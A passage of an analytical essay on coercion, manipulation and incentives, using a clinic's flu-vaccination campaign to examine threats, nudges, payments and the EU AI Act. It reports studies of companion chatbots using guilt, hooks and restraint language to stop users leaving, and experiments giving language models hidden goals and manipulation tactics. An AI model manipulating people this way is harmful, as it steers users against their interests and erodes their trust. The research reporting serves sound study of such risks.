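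Alan Wertheimer's 1987 account uses a moral baseline. A proposal is a threat if refusing it would leave the person worse off than she has a right to be, and it coerces her only if she also has no reasonable alternative to giving in. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion*, he thought several baselines were useful, depending on what was at issue. His account handles both the slave owner and merchant cases, but it depends on first settling what people have a right to. Philosophers who favour a moral baseline disagree about how to set it. *Coercive Wage Offers* notes that some would consider overall welfare as well as prior rights.

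The choice of baseline matters even for a lost discount. Suppose the clinic also charges $30 a visit for travel advice. It announces that the price will rise to $40 in November, but will stay at $30 for anyone who has had a flu vaccination.

| Baseline | Vaccinated patient | Unvaccinated patient | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The old price, $30 | No change | $10 worse off | Threat |
| The new price, $40 | $10 better off | No change | Offer |
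| What the clinic owes its patients, if it may set its own prices | Loses nothing she is owed | Loses nothing she is owed | Not a threat |

Patients pay the same amounts in every row. The announcement would not be coercive on Wertheimer's account even if it were a threat, because most people could reasonably pay the extra $10 and stay unvaccinated.

Like a threat, a warning of a real danger mentions a bad consequence of refusing. "Without the vaccination, your chance of catching flu is 4 in 100 instead of 2 in 100" is a warning, because the clinic does not cause the flu. "Unvaccinated patients may wait longer for an appointment" is a threat worded as a forecast, because the clinic decides who waits. A program can't tell the two apart by wording alone; it also has to know whether the sender controls the consequence.

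The sender matters even more when it is an employer. "We hope all staff will have had their flu vaccination by 30 November" is harmless from a clinic, but from a manager who allocates shifts it may suggest an unstated penalty. On Nozick's baseline, cutting an employee's shifts would make her worse off than she expected. On a moral baseline, the answer depends on her contract and the law. If the employer may cut her hours for any reason, there may be no threat at all, which is an odd result for someone who can't afford to lose a shift. *Of Theories of Coercion* distinguishes accounts like these, which focus on how the recipient's situation changes, from accounts that focus on the coercer. The second approach suits this case better because the message's force comes from the manager's power. The employer could remove much of that force by having an outside clinic keep the records and promising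 staff that no manager will see them.

For the clinic, a cautious rule would combine the two baselines. Refusing must leave patients no worse off than if the clinic had never written, and the clinic must not make anything it already owes them depend on accepting. This rule bans the message about prescriptions, and it bans the two-tier price unless the clinic was going to charge unvaccinated patients $40 anyway. It is stricter than a ban on coercion, but the clinic loses little because it can offer a voucher instead. The rule doesn't limit how generous an offer can be, so preventing payments too large to refuse is left to the spending limit.

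### Pressure without a threat

Even if threats are banned, the clinic can still pressure people to get vaccinated in many ways. None of the tactics below removes an option or penalises people for refusing.

| Pressure | Example | Would an honesty rule stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| Guilt | "Our nurse kept a place for you on Tuesday and you didn't come." | Not if it happened |
| Fear | "A healthy woman of your age died of flu here last winter." | Only the fair-impression rule, if patients come away overestimating the risk |
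| False urgency | "Book today or miss out." | Yes, if the clinic has doses until February |
| Social conformity | "You are one of the last on your street without it." | Not if it is true |
| Repeated contact | A true reminder every day for a month | No |
| Obstacles to leaving | "To cancel your reminders, telephone between 9 and 10 on a weekday." | No |

Someone who approves messages one at a time will also miss repeated contact, because each reminder is unobjectionable on its own. An obstacle to refusing may be outside the messages, such as a cancellation page that works only on a desktop computer.

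### Testing whether people can refuse

Repetition and obstacles do leave records, however, so the clinic can test for them without first agreeing on a definition of manipulation. It could make four checks:

1. Count the taps, words and minutes that it takes to accept and to refuse. Refusing should take no more than accepting.
2. Count the messages that a patient receives after refusing. One confirmation is reasonable, and after that the clinic should send nothing more about flu this season.
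3. Compare the later prices and waiting times of patients who refused with those of similar patients who never received the message. They should be the same.
4. Have testers refuse in ordinary words, such as "not for me, thanks", and count how often the model goes on arguing.

The fourth check needs a fair number of trials. If the model stops in all 200 trials, its true failure rate is probably below 1.5%. It could still fail to stop for up to 30 of 2,000 patients who refuse.

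The clinic must also decide what counts as a refusal. "Maybe later" could be a polite no or a request for a reminder. A sensible rule would allow one reminder, at a time the patient chooses. For the first check, the wording of the buttons matters as well as the number of taps. Websites sometimes label the refusal button "No, I like paying full price", a practice called confirm-shaming.

The reserved appointment in the clinic's earlier example passes if a one-word reply cancels it and the clinic charges nothing for missing it. The message about the widow's husband also passes if she can decline with one tap and the clinic then never contacts her about flu again. These checks can detect pressure that continues after a refusal, but not a single manipulative sentence that comes before it.

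### Companion apps that respond to goodbyes

Companion apps, which offer a chatbot as a friend or partner, are a good test of what happens after someone says no, because some users announce that they are leaving. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) found that users said goodbye in 11.5% to 23.2% of conversations across three datasets, and more often in longer conversations. Many of these apps earn money from advertising or subscriptions, so their owners benefit when users stay.

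The researchers had GPT-4o pose as a user of six popular apps. It exchanged four pairs of messages with the app's chatbot and then said goodbye, 200 times per app. Two of the researchers classified the replies.

| App | Replies classed as manipulative |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59.0% |
| Talkie | 57.0% |
| Replika | 31.0% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The average for the first five apps was 37.4%. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, gave no manipulative replies, so a companion chatbot can evidently let users leave without manipulating them. The classification was broad enough to include replies that some people would consider ordinary politeness, such as "You're leaving already?" About a third of the manipulative replies were of this kind, suggesting that the user was leaving too soon. Another 21% implied that leaving would hurt the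 chatbot, and 13% used the language of physical restraint.

De Freitas and colleagues then tested the tactics on 1,161 American adults. Each chatted with a bot for 15 minutes, said goodbye and received one of six replies. They could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes.

| Reply to the goodbye | Extra time | Extra messages |
|---|---|---|
| A friendly goodbye (control) | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
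| Guilt: "I exist solely for you, remember?" | 42 seconds | 0.9 |
| Leaving too soon: "You're leaving already?" | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| Demand for an answer: "You're just going to leave?" | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| Restraint: the bot grabs the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| A hook: "I want to say one more thing" | 98 seconds | 3.6 |

The guilt message had the smallest effect of the five tactics. Participants' ratings of their own feelings suggested that curiosity and anger kept people talking, while guilt and enjoyment explained none of the effect. The researchers also read 250 conversations that continued after a manipulative reply. In 75% of them the person repeated that they wanted to leave. 43% of people replied politely, and one person responded to the chatbot's pleas by reassuring it.

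Participants said goodbye because the experimenters told them to, so they may have been more willing to stay than someone who needed to leave. The control reply also closed the conversation, while the others invited an answer, and the experiment did not test whether a harmless question would also have kept people for a while. The hook is still a useful case for designing rules, because it contains no threat, no guilt and no obvious falsehood. A ban on threats or guilt would allow it, but a rule that contact stops after a goodbye would prohibit it.

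In a final experiment, the same tactics made people more likely to say they would abandon the app or criticise it to others, especially when the language was coercive or needy. A company that optimised only for minutes of use would not see this reaction until later.

### Counting manipulative cues

To limit pressure before a refusal, a sponsor needs some way to recognise it in the text. Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested one method, which is to count manipulative cues, in nine experiments with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. The model was Gemini 3 Pro, and the researchers worked with eight cues:

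- appeals to guilt
- appeals to fear, by exaggerating or inventing dangers
- false urgency or scarcity
- pressure to conform
- false promises
- blaming or disparaging an out-group
- making people doubt the institutions and people around them
- making people doubt their own memory or judgement

Each participant considered a public policy, a choice between a safe and a risky investment fund, or a choice between two food supplements. They gave their view on a scale from 0 to 100, learned more about the subject, and gave their view again. They then had two chances to act on that view, one of which involved giving up or risking part of a bonus of a few dollars. The researchers revealed at the end that the funds, supplements and charities were fictitious.

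About a third of participants read cards with arguments that favoured one side. The rest talked to the model for at least five rounds. The model had a hidden goal in both AI conditions. In one, it also had instructions to use the cues. In the other, its instructions were not to deceive people or invent misinformation, and they didn't mention the cues. The comparison between AI and cards is therefore between two kinds of one-sided persuasion.

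The researchers counted cues only in the policy conversations. When the model had instructions to use cues, 30.3% of its responses contained at least one, compared with 8.8% when it had the instruction not to deceive. If cues occurred independently across responses, about 37% of five-response conversations would contain at least one at the lower rate, and 84% at the higher rate. In practice cues probably cluster, so fewer conversations would contain one.

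The percentages below are calculated from the study's participant counts. "Strengthened" means people who were neutral or already leaned the favoured way moved at least halfway to the end of the scale. "Changed sides" means people who leaned the other way crossed the midpoint.

| Outcome | Cards | AI told not to deceive | AI told to use cues | Did the two AI conditions differ significantly? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
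| Policy: view strengthened | 47% | 55% | 56% | No |
| Policy: changed sides | 31% | 46% | 49% | No |
| Policy: agreed to sign a petition | 34% | 39% | 40% | No |
| Policy: donated | 12% | 15% | 15% | No |
| Finance: view strengthened | 17% | 42% | 49% | Yes |
| Finance: changed sides | 35% | 62% | 65% | No |
| Finance: sought an adviser | 17% | 19% | 20% | No |
| Finance: invested the bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% | No |
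| Health: view strengthened | 58% | 50% | 59% | Yes |
| Health: changed sides | 46% | 41% | 55% | Yes |
| Health: sought an adviser | 20% | 21% | 21% | No |
| Health: paid for a trial | 10% | 10% | 11% | No |

Instructions to use cues affected beliefs about health and one measure of belief in finance, but had no detectable effect on any belief about policy or on any of the six actions. Even with over 1,000 people in each AI condition, the experiments could have missed a small effect. For example, the observed gap in investing the bonus was 2.4 points, with a 95% interval extending about 4 points either side.

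This is fairly good news for an honest sponsor, which would probably lose few actions by giving up guilt and false urgency. It is less reassuring for a regulator who wants to use the cue rate as a safeguard. Under a limit of 10% of responses, for example, the model told not to deceive would pass at 8.8%, although it had a hidden goal and raised petition signing by about 5 points more than the cards did. A low cue rate means that people faced fewer crude tactics, which matters if those tactics are wrong in themselves, but the model may have influenced them just as much.

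The instructions in the two AI conditions differed in more than the cues, since only one told the model not to deceive. The researchers also didn't count cues in the finance and health conversations, where the differences in effect appeared. The extra belief change there could have come from more cues, more false claims or something else. Akbulut and colleagues suspect that in the health conversations, the model's safety training made it stick closely to its instructions and become less engaging. Participants rated it more repetitive and less knowledgeable on health than on the other subjects.

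Some cues may even have made the model less persuasive. In the policy conversations, people were less likely to move towards the model's position when it appealed to guilt or fear, and more likely to when it blamed an out-group or cast doubt on institutions. These are correlations, and the model may have appealed to guilt because a person was already resisting, so a clinic would be unwise to conclude that guilt never works.

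The counting is also unreliable. The language model that did it agreed with experts on 94.8% of clear examples but matched human labels on only 57.3% of a deliberately difficult set. On a small sample of difficult cases, experts agreed with the model only slightly more than chance, and even less with laypeople. A cue counter could therefore reject blatant messages automatically, but a person needs to review borderline ones, and a second reviewer may disagree.

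The results also varied by country. Participants in India differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of the 24 comparisons, so a sponsor can't assume that a message tested in one country will put the same pressure on people in another.

### A hidden goal without a list of tactics

A smaller experiment gives another reason to doubt that a list of tactics is enough. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gave 233 participants hypothetical choices about purchases or emotional problems, each with one good option and three harmful ones. The harmful purchases, for example, were a product that probably didn't exist, one that was over budget, and one with a low price but expensive subscription fees. Participants rated the options, talked to GPT-4o for at least ten turns, and rated them again.

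One version of the model had instructions to help. A second had a hidden goal and a points system that gave it 100 points for steering the person to a particular harmful option, 50 for another harmful option and nothing for the good one. A third had the same goal and points, plus a list of manipulation strategies from psychology.

| Outcome | Helpful AI | Hidden goal | Hidden goal and strategies |
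|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases: switched to a harmful option | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Purchases: switched to the good option | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Emotional problems: switched to a harmful option | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Emotional problems: switched to the good option | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |

Giving the model the list of strategies did not detectably increase the number of harmful choices, but it may have made the model's hidden motive easier to notice. In the purchase scenarios, 28.9% of people mentioned signs of a hidden motive unprompted when the model had the list, compared with 13.2% when it had only the goal. Most people in both groups still called the model helpful.

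Sabour and colleagues conclude that a hidden objective alone is enough to cause harm, but their experiment doesn't quite isolate the objective. All three versions had the person's personality scores, but the two manipulative ones were also told to consider the weaknesses that went with those scores. Each group had only about 40 people, who each made three hypothetical choices. The differences are too large to be chance, but they may not carry over to people spending their own money.

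Counting cues such as guilt and urgency would have missed most of what the third version did. Its most common tactic was inducing pleasure, at 30% of responses in the purchase scenarios and 46% in the emotional ones. Guilt trips made up 2% and 5%, and urgency 3% and 0.3%. A ban on threats would have missed nearly all of this behaviour, since a buyer is still free to refuse a pleasant adviser who recommends the wrong product. Honesty rules would catch the invented facts, and a disclosure rule might have made the buyer more careful by telling her the goal.

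### Article 5 of the EU AI Act

European law approaches the problem through harm. The European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* break the ban on manipulation in Article 5(1)(a) into four conditions, all of which must hold:

1. Someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system deploys subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
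3. The techniques have the aim or the effect of materially distorting behaviour. They must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide something they otherwise would not have.
4. The decision causes significant harm to someone, or is reasonably likely to.

"Purposefully" is misleading, because nobody has to intend the manipulation. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* describes how the final text came to cover systems that have a distorting effect, even if that isn't their aim. The Commission gives the example of a system that learns manipulative techniques from its training data or because they earn a reward. An optimisation loop that arrives at guilt trips by trial and error could therefore meet the second condition, even if the clinic asked only for better attendance. The ban also covers techniques that people notice but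 can't resist, so an open guilt trip could qualify.

The harm condition excludes far more cases from the ban. The harm may be physical, psychological or financial, and the Commission considers factors such as its severity, how many people it affects, how vulnerable they are, and whether it lasts. Short-term, reversible effects count for less unless they happen often. The widow's message would therefore almost certainly be lawful. A separate ban, Article 5(1)(b), covers systems that exploit vulnerability due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation, but it also targets significant harm.

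A companion app that keeps someone talking for another 80 seconds would probably also be lawful. But the Commission's examples include a companion app that makes users emotionally dependent and encourages addiction-like behaviour, with suicide among the possible harms. A regulator would have to show that such harm was reasonably likely and trace it to the app's techniques. Counting manipulative goodbyes would help trace the harm, but the regulator would still need most of the evidence.

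The maximum fine is €35 million or, for a company, 7% of worldwide annual turnover if that is higher. The Commission says authorities should interpret the prohibitions narrowly because the penalties are so severe.

The Commission published the guidelines on 4 February 2025, two days after the prohibitions began to apply, and formally adopted them that July, according to BioDiritto's *Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025). They are not binding, and the Commission's announcement, *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025), leaves authoritative interpretation to the EU's Court of Justice. The Digital Omnibus, an amending regulation applicable from 27 July 2026 according to Mayer Brown (2026), has since added prohibitions concerning AI "nudification" apps and AI-generated child sexual abuse material, which apply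 from 2 December 2026. The 2025 guidelines don't cover these additions, according to Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank.

EU countries had until 2 August 2025 to name the authorities that enforce Article 5. The Future of Privacy Forum describes enforcement as highly fragmented, and the Commission wants authorities to judge significant harm case by case. So a sponsor can't be sure in advance how much harm would count as significant.

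## Budgets and payments: what a spending limit restrains

The clinic's third constraint keeps expected payments within $20,000, which is enough for 2,000 vouchers of $10. These vouchers would lead to fewer than 2,000 additional vaccinations, because the clinic has to give one to everyone who comes, and most of those people would have come without one.

### The cost of one extra vaccination

Suppose the clinic offers *N* patients a payment *p* for having a flu vaccination. A share *a*₀ would come without the offer and a share *a*₁ come with it. The clinic pays *N* × *p* × *a*₁ and gains *N* × (*a*₁ − *a*₀) patients. Dividing the first by the second gives

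> cost per extra vaccination = *p* × *a*₁ / (*a*₁ − *a*₀)

If a $10 voucher raises attendance from 30% to 42%, each extra vaccination costs 10 × 0.42 / 0.12 = $35, because 30 of every 42 vouchers go to patients who would have come anyway. In a group whose attendance rises from 10% to 22%, the same gain of 12 percentage points costs $18.33 per extra vaccination, because only 10 of every 22 vouchers go to such patients.

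The gap between a payment's face value and its cost per extra vaccination can be much wider. *Increasing Influenza Vaccination in Primary Healthcare Workers Using Solidary Incentives* estimates what a small charitable incentive, run with UNICEF, would have cost across one region's primary care. The region would have spent €5,506 on 9,332 vaccinated workers, or about €0.59 each. Only 516 of those workers would not have been vaccinated without the incentive, so each extra vaccination would have cost €10.67, about 18 times as much. Trials rarely report the cost per extra vaccination. *A synthesis of economic data from randomized trials of recipient-focused interventions* covers eleven studies that paid people to get vaccinated, and all of them gave only the face value of the payment.

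Some of the extra patients may also have come later without the money. *Incentives to Vaccinate*, a field experiment by Campos-Mercade, Meier and Meier with 5,324 people, found that a guaranteed $20 raised uptake by 13 percentage points in the short run and 9 in the long run. With the same effects, a clinic where 30% would have come anyway would pay 43 of every 100 patients, or $860 in total. Each extra vaccination would cost $66 based on the short-run increase and $96 based on the long-run increase.

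### Whom the optimiser pays

Offering $10 to all 10,000 patients would cost the clinic $42,000, more than twice its limit. The clinic therefore has to make the offer to fewer patients or reduce the amount, and the choice makes a large difference.

Suppose the clinic's records divide the patients into two halves. In one half 10% usually come, in the other 50%, and $10 adds 12 points in both. Suppose also that the response is proportional, so that each dollar adds 1.2 points. The clinic could spend its $20,000 in any of these ways:

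| Offer | Extra vaccinations |
|---|---|
| $10 to 4,762 patients drawn by lot | 571 |
| $5.47 to everyone | 656 |
| $10 to all 5,000 unlikely patients, then to 1,452 of the regulars | 774 |
| $14.56 to the unlikely patients, nothing to the regulars | 874 |

An optimiser that counts only extra vaccinations chooses the last row. Patients who have come every autumn for ten years get nothing, while others get $14.56 for the same ten-minute visit. If the regulars find out, some may skip a year to qualify. Under these assumptions, the clinic would give 218 fewer vaccinations if it made everyone the same offer, and the formula doesn't measure whether equal treatment is worth that loss.

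The calculation also assumes that reluctant patients respond to money as much as willing ones do. They needn't respond quite as much for the targeting to make sense. In the 10% group, a $10 voucher that adds only 4 points still costs only $35 per extra vaccination. But it may add nothing. In mid-2021, Chang, Jacobson and colleagues offered $10 or $50 to unvaccinated members of a US Medicaid plan, and neither amount increased vaccinations (*Financial Incentives and Other Nudges Do Not Increase COVID-19 Vaccinations*). People who were still unvaccinated by then had already turned down a free, widely promoted vaccine.

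A better-informed optimiser would target patients by responsiveness rather than past attendance. In *Effects of Lottery Incentives for Influenza Vaccination*, Moran, Rosenbaum and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 57,579 patients with upcoming appointments to no contact, a reminder, $1 in cash or a scratch-off lottery ticket. They then used causal forests, a machine-learning method, to estimate how much an offer would change the behaviour of each kind of patient. The most responsive quarter were 3 to 4 times as likely to respond to the incentives as the least responsive quarter. Reminders worked about equally well on everyone, so a sponsor gains little by choosing who gets one.

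Choosing patients by their responsiveness also raises a question of fairness. The model used health records and data about the areas where patients lived, and a small payment presumably matters more to people with less money. An optimiser might therefore direct offers towards poorer areas, which many people would welcome. It might also leave out frail patients who need the vaccination most, if they are hard to persuade. The clinic can check for this by comparing the patients who receive offers with those most at risk from flu.

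Targeting incentives doesn't always make them more effective. In *Incentives to Vaccinate*, a guaranteed $20 raised uptake more than incentives tailored to the individual, and people's attitudes to vaccination did not predict who would respond.

### Nudges against payments

A text message costs about a cent, so it has a huge cost advantage if it works at all. The best current attempt to measure that advantage is *The Value of Behavioral Policies* (List, Rodemeier and colleagues, 2026), which the columnist Tim Harford highlighted in *Nudge or tax?* (2026). The paper collects 1,289 estimates from 610 studies of nudges and prices in the markets for cigarettes, alcohol, flu vaccination, household electricity and household water. It counts reminders, defaults, planning prompts and all kinds of information as nudges.

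To compare the two instruments, they asked how large a price change would have the same effect as the average nudge. They call this the equivalent price change:

> equivalent price change = average effect of nudges (%) / price elasticity

The elasticity is the percentage change in demand when the price changes by 1%.

| Market | Average effect of a nudge | Price elasticity | Equivalent price change |
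|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 4.75% less use | 0.45 | 10.7% tax |
| Water | 6.53% less use | 0.38 | 17.3% tax |
| Cigarettes | about 14% less demand | 0.49 | 28.1% tax |
| Alcohol | 19.1% less drinking | 0.57 | 34.2% tax |
| Flu vaccination | 34.8% more uptake | 0.33 | 104.2% subsidy |

The last row suggests that a reminder is more effective than making the vaccine free. At the clinic, a 34.8% increase would raise attendance from 30% to about 40%, or 1,040 extra patients. No way of spending the $20,000 on vouchers would bring in as many.

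The vaccination figure is also the weakest of the five. It is based on nine price estimates, compared with 560 for alcohol. A few very successful trials raise the average nudge effect. The median effect is 18.4%, which by the same formula is equivalent to a subsidy of only 56%. List and colleagues found signs of publication bias in the flu studies, meaning that trials with disappointing results were less likely to be published, though they report that correcting for it doesn't change their main conclusions. The clinic's vaccine is already free, so a voucher makes the price negative, and there is little evidence on how people respond to negative prices.

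Messages still have the advantage in cost. If texting all 10,000 patients costs $100 and achieves a tenth of the median effect, the clinic gains 55 patients at $1.81 each, compared with $35 each through vouchers. List and colleagues found that nudges changed behaviour more per dollar in all five markets, and about four times as much in flu vaccination.

The ranking changes when they compare total benefit instead of benefit per dollar. A clinic's second and third reminders add less than its first, while a government can keep raising a subsidy. By their estimates, the best flu subsidy is worth $61 per person and the nudge $28. In electricity, the best tax is worth about seven times as much as the best nudge. Harford compares nudges to draught excluders, which repay their cost many times over but won't warm a house as much as new windows would. Cigarettes were the exception, with nudges ahead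 on both measures.

In their main welfare estimates, List and colleagues assume that every response to a nudge corrects a mistake, such as forgetting an appointment. A message that frightened people into the clinic would therefore score as well as a reminder that brought in the same number. They also tried a much less generous assumption for health, based on experiments by Allcott and colleagues, in which nudges correct only about 17% of the mistake. Prices then did better in total than nudges in all five markets. But even this version assumes that nudges move people in the right direction, so a sponsor can't use the results to defend a message whose honesty is in doubt.

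The clinic could both send the text and offer the voucher, as Harford recommends, but it should not expect the combined effect to equal the sum of the two separate effects. In the few studies that tested both prices and nudges, the people who responded to prices also tended to respond to nudges. The correlation was 0.64 for energy and 0.32 for cigarettes, and only the energy correlation was statistically significant.

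### When payment weakens other reasons

Some patients get vaccinated to protect a grandchild, or because it seems the decent thing to do. If a payment weakens these motives, economists and psychologists say it crowds them out. *Economic incentives and social preferences* (Bowles and Polanía-Reyes, 2011) surveyed 50 experiments and found that payments often weakened social motives but could also strengthen them.

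Offering to pay people to get vaccinated can put them off, because they may infer that something is wrong with the vaccine. *Vaccine Incentives Harm Intrinsic Motivation* (2025) describes an experiment with 513 vaccine-hesitant adults in which one in seven were willing to get a COVID-19 vaccine unpaid but declined when asked to consider a payment. Considering payment also lowered their belief that the vaccine was safe by 9 points. Immunization Economics' *Cash incentives may reduce COVID-19 vaccination intentions in some contexts* reports that hypothetical offers reduced intentions by up to 22% in Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan but had no significant effect in Tajikistan.

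These experiments measured what people said they would do. Studies of actual vaccinations are more reassuring. All nine price estimates collected by List and colleagues show higher uptake when the price falls. The review *Do COVID-19 Vaccination Policies Backfire?* found little evidence that payment programmes undermine vaccination, and *Financial incentives for vaccination do not have negative unintended consequences* (Schneider, Campos-Mercade and colleagues, 2023) reached the conclusion stated in its title. In conservation, the worry is that farmers will stop caring for the land once payments end. *Payment for ecosystem services and crowding of conservation behavior* (Vorlaufer, Steimanis and Plassenberg, 2025) pooled 44,540 decisions by 2,894 people and found no such effect on average.

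Kornhauser, Lu and Tontrup, in *Why Incentives Don't Crowd Out Prosocial Motivation*, suggest why payment may do less to undermine people's motivation to get vaccinated than their motivation to give blood. They assume that people like to show that they care about others, and that being paid can make this less convincing, since a paid blood donor might only want the money. Vaccination protects the patient as well as the people around her, so it isn't clear proof of generosity even when unpaid, and a voucher therefore does less to weaken that impression.

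The main reason for doubt is a trial in the German city of Ravensburg, reported in *Financial Incentives for COVID-19 Vaccination* (Ternovski, Jilke and colleagues, 2025). It included all 41,548 registered adults, apart from a few exclusions. At half the addresses, one resident received a letter offering €20 for getting vaccinated at one of seven public events, plus another €20 if more than 900 residents took part. Of the 5,016 people with the offer, 87 came, compared with 99 of 5,016 similar people without it, a difference that chance could easily explain. People living with someone who had the offer were 0.29 percentage points less likely to get a booster.

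That drop disappeared when the researchers counted later events that the letters hadn't mentioned. The first events had long queues, and staff turned latecomers away. Housemates may have assumed that the crowd had come for the money and decided to wait. The trial is therefore better evidence about paying people when vaccine is scarce than about lost goodwill. It does show a gap in the cost formula, which includes only people who receive an offer, so it would leave out any effect on the rest of the household.

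The wording of the message also matters. In three experiments and an alumni fundraising campaign, *The Interactive Effect of Incentive Salience and Prosocial Motivation on Prosocial Behavior* found that making an incentive prominent worked better on people with little prosocial motivation. A language model could easily use this finding by opening one patient's message with the voucher and another's with her grandchildren. Both messages would be true, and neither patient would know about the other version.

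### Paying for the wrong thing

When a sponsor rewards a proxy for the behaviour it wants, people have an incentive to produce the proxy instead. A Chinese medical-device company demonstrated this in 2025, using penalties rather than payments. Only 14.8% of its staff tried its internal AI assistant in the first month, so the company ordered about 5,000 employees to submit at least 200 queries a month. It gave employees a formal warning the first time they missed the target and fined them 200 yuan, about 2% of average monthly pay, if they missed it repeatedly.

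Gong, Hou and colleagues (2026) analysed the logs in *When Less Is More*. The order got people to try the assistant, and 59.1% had used it by the end of June. But among those who used it in a given month, 12% submitted exactly 200 queries and 95% submitted no more than 220. Reaching 200 could save someone a fine, but any further queries were useful only for their answers. Repeated or off-task queries made up 31% of the total. People submitted about 3% of the month's queries per working day in the first half of each month, rising to 7–8% a day as the deadline approached.

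In July, after employees complained about the time this took, headquarters cut the target to 100. Some branches passed the change on at once and others months later or not at all, so the researchers could compare them. The lower target reduced use by about 29 queries per employee a month, and about 90% of the lost queries were repeated or off-task. The number of useful queries hardly changed. Among the 500 or so sales staff whose results the company recorded, sales rose by 7%. That figure comes from only eight branches, but it is consistent with the other evidence that employees had been spending working hours typing questions nobody needed answered.

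An optimiser measuring queries would have recorded the cut as a failure. The same error would occur at the clinic if it paid for bookings, since patients could book, collect the voucher and stay at home. If patients missed 31% of paid bookings, each one kept would cost 45% more than it appeared. Vaccination is hard to fake, so a clinic that pays only after the injection avoids most of this problem. A programme that pays for self-reported behaviour, such as exercise or screen time, does not have this protection.

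### When an offer is too large

Some employers have offered far more than a grocery voucher for COVID-19 vaccination. Amazon gave warehouse and grocery workers $40 per shot, while the payroll software firm DLGL Technologies offered up to $2,500 (Sellers, 2026, *The reminder email that works as well as a $2,500 bonus*). Such an offer takes nothing away from those who refuse, so it satisfies the rule against coercion. But research ethicists worry about undue inducement, an offer so attractive that it leads people to misjudge a risk or accept one they have good reason to refuse.

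Suppose a cleaner who takes home $1,800 a month and is behind with the rent once had a severe allergic reaction to a vaccine. If she were offered $10 to get vaccinated, she would tell the nurse about the reaction and go home, but for $2,500 she might keep quiet. A well-paid programmer with the same history could more easily give up the $2,500 and tell the nurse. The size of the offer is a problem because it gives the cleaner a reason to hide the fact the nurse most needs to know.

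If she had no such history, it would be much harder to say what was wrong with paying her, since both the vaccination and the money would be good for her. A cap meant to protect her would leave her poorer, and possibly unvaccinated, even though she was able to make the choice well without it. She would be entitled to ask who the cap was meant to benefit. Its defenders can rightly answer that poverty leaves her less free to say no, but withdrawing the offer does nothing about her poverty.

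The objection is therefore strongest when the act is risky, when the risk varies from person to person, or when money would lead someone to do something she deeply opposes and later regret it. For a routine flu vaccination, the clinic could meet most of the objection by paying patients to attend a consultation, whether or not they then have the injection. The cleaner could then tell the truth and still collect the money. The clinic would also pay some people who declined, so each extra vaccination would cost it more.

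Experiments can test whether a payment changes behaviour, but a payment that works can still be objectionable. *Large and small financial incentives may motivate COVID-19 vaccination* (Fishman, Mandell and colleagues, 2023) tested the claim that large payments backfire among unvaccinated Americans with incomes below $80,000. It concluded that both large and small payments may motivate them to get vaccinated. *What money shouldn't buy?* (Campos-Mercade, Meier and colleagues, 2025) found that the public opposes incentives for healthy behaviour even though it correctly believes they are effective, and that policymakers are, if anything, more opposed.

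A limit on total spending doesn't rule out large offers. The clinic's $20,000 would pay for eight bonuses of $2,500. An optimiser set to maximise vaccinations would not spend it that way, because each extra vaccination costs at least as much as the payment. A sponsor that needed only eight people, perhaps for a risky drug trial, would not have that reason to keep payments small. Protecting those people requires a limit on what each one can receive.

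### What happens when the money is short

The budget restricts payments but barely restricts messages. The 10,000 texts would cost $100 whether they were informative or cruel. A tight limit might even make manipulation worse by pushing an optimiser from payments towards psychological pressure.

Suppose the clinic's director has to reach 40% attendance and an honest reminder gets her to 35%. If each dollar still adds 1.2 percentage points, a $4.17 voucher closes the gap for about $16,700, which is within the limit. If the limit is cut to $5,000, the clinic can afford vouchers of only $1.25 at 40% attendance, and these add 1.5 points. The other 3.5 points have to come from the messages, and the limit doesn't restrain guilt, fear or repeated reminders because they cost nothing.

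This is an argument, not an experimental result, and it depends on the target. An optimiser set only to maximise attendance would use the most effective wording at any budget, so cutting the budget would not lead it to apply more pressure. A smaller budget encourages pressure when the sponsor must reach a fixed level of attendance, or when it dislikes pressure somewhat but not enough to prohibit it. A more effective message also leaves less money for each voucher, since the clinic pays everyone the message brings in. If better wording raised attendance from 40% to 45%, the $20,000 would cover vouchers of $4.44 instead of $5.

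No published experiment seems to vary an AI persuader's budget and count the pressure tactics that follow. Researchers could easily run one by giving a model the same target with three different budgets and having raters who don't know the budget score the messages. For now, the evidence comes from people. Harford recalls that David Cameron, shortly before he became British prime minister, asked how to make things better "without spending more money" and proposed showing households what their neighbours spend on electricity. List and colleagues share other economists' concern that governments choose nudges because they are politically easier than taxes. Both cases show a shift from prices to psychology, but comparing households with their neighbours is much milder than exploiting a bereavement.

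In Google DeepMind's experiments, however, telling a model to use guilt, false urgency and similar cues had no detectable effect on what people did. An optimiser that measured actions might therefore gain little from crude pressure. Relying on this would be rash, because the optimiser would search for whatever tactics did work.

A clinic could make the budget more useful by counting the time people spend reading its messages as spending. A text that takes 20 seconds to read, sent daily for a month to 10,000 people, takes up about 1,670 hours in total. At $15 an hour that is $25,000, more than the clinic's whole budget. A single reminder to the same people would cost about $830. This would discourage nagging, but it wouldn't discourage cruel messages, since they take no longer to read than kind ones.

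### Limits on length, speed and contact

Another way to restrict messages is to limit how much the AI can write, how fast it can reply and how often it can make contact. Hackenburg and colleagues tested two of these limits in the paper that also reported the donation study. In their first study, AI changed opinions on British political issues more than elite debaters did. The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of major international competitions. In the second study, the researchers looked for ways to close the gap.

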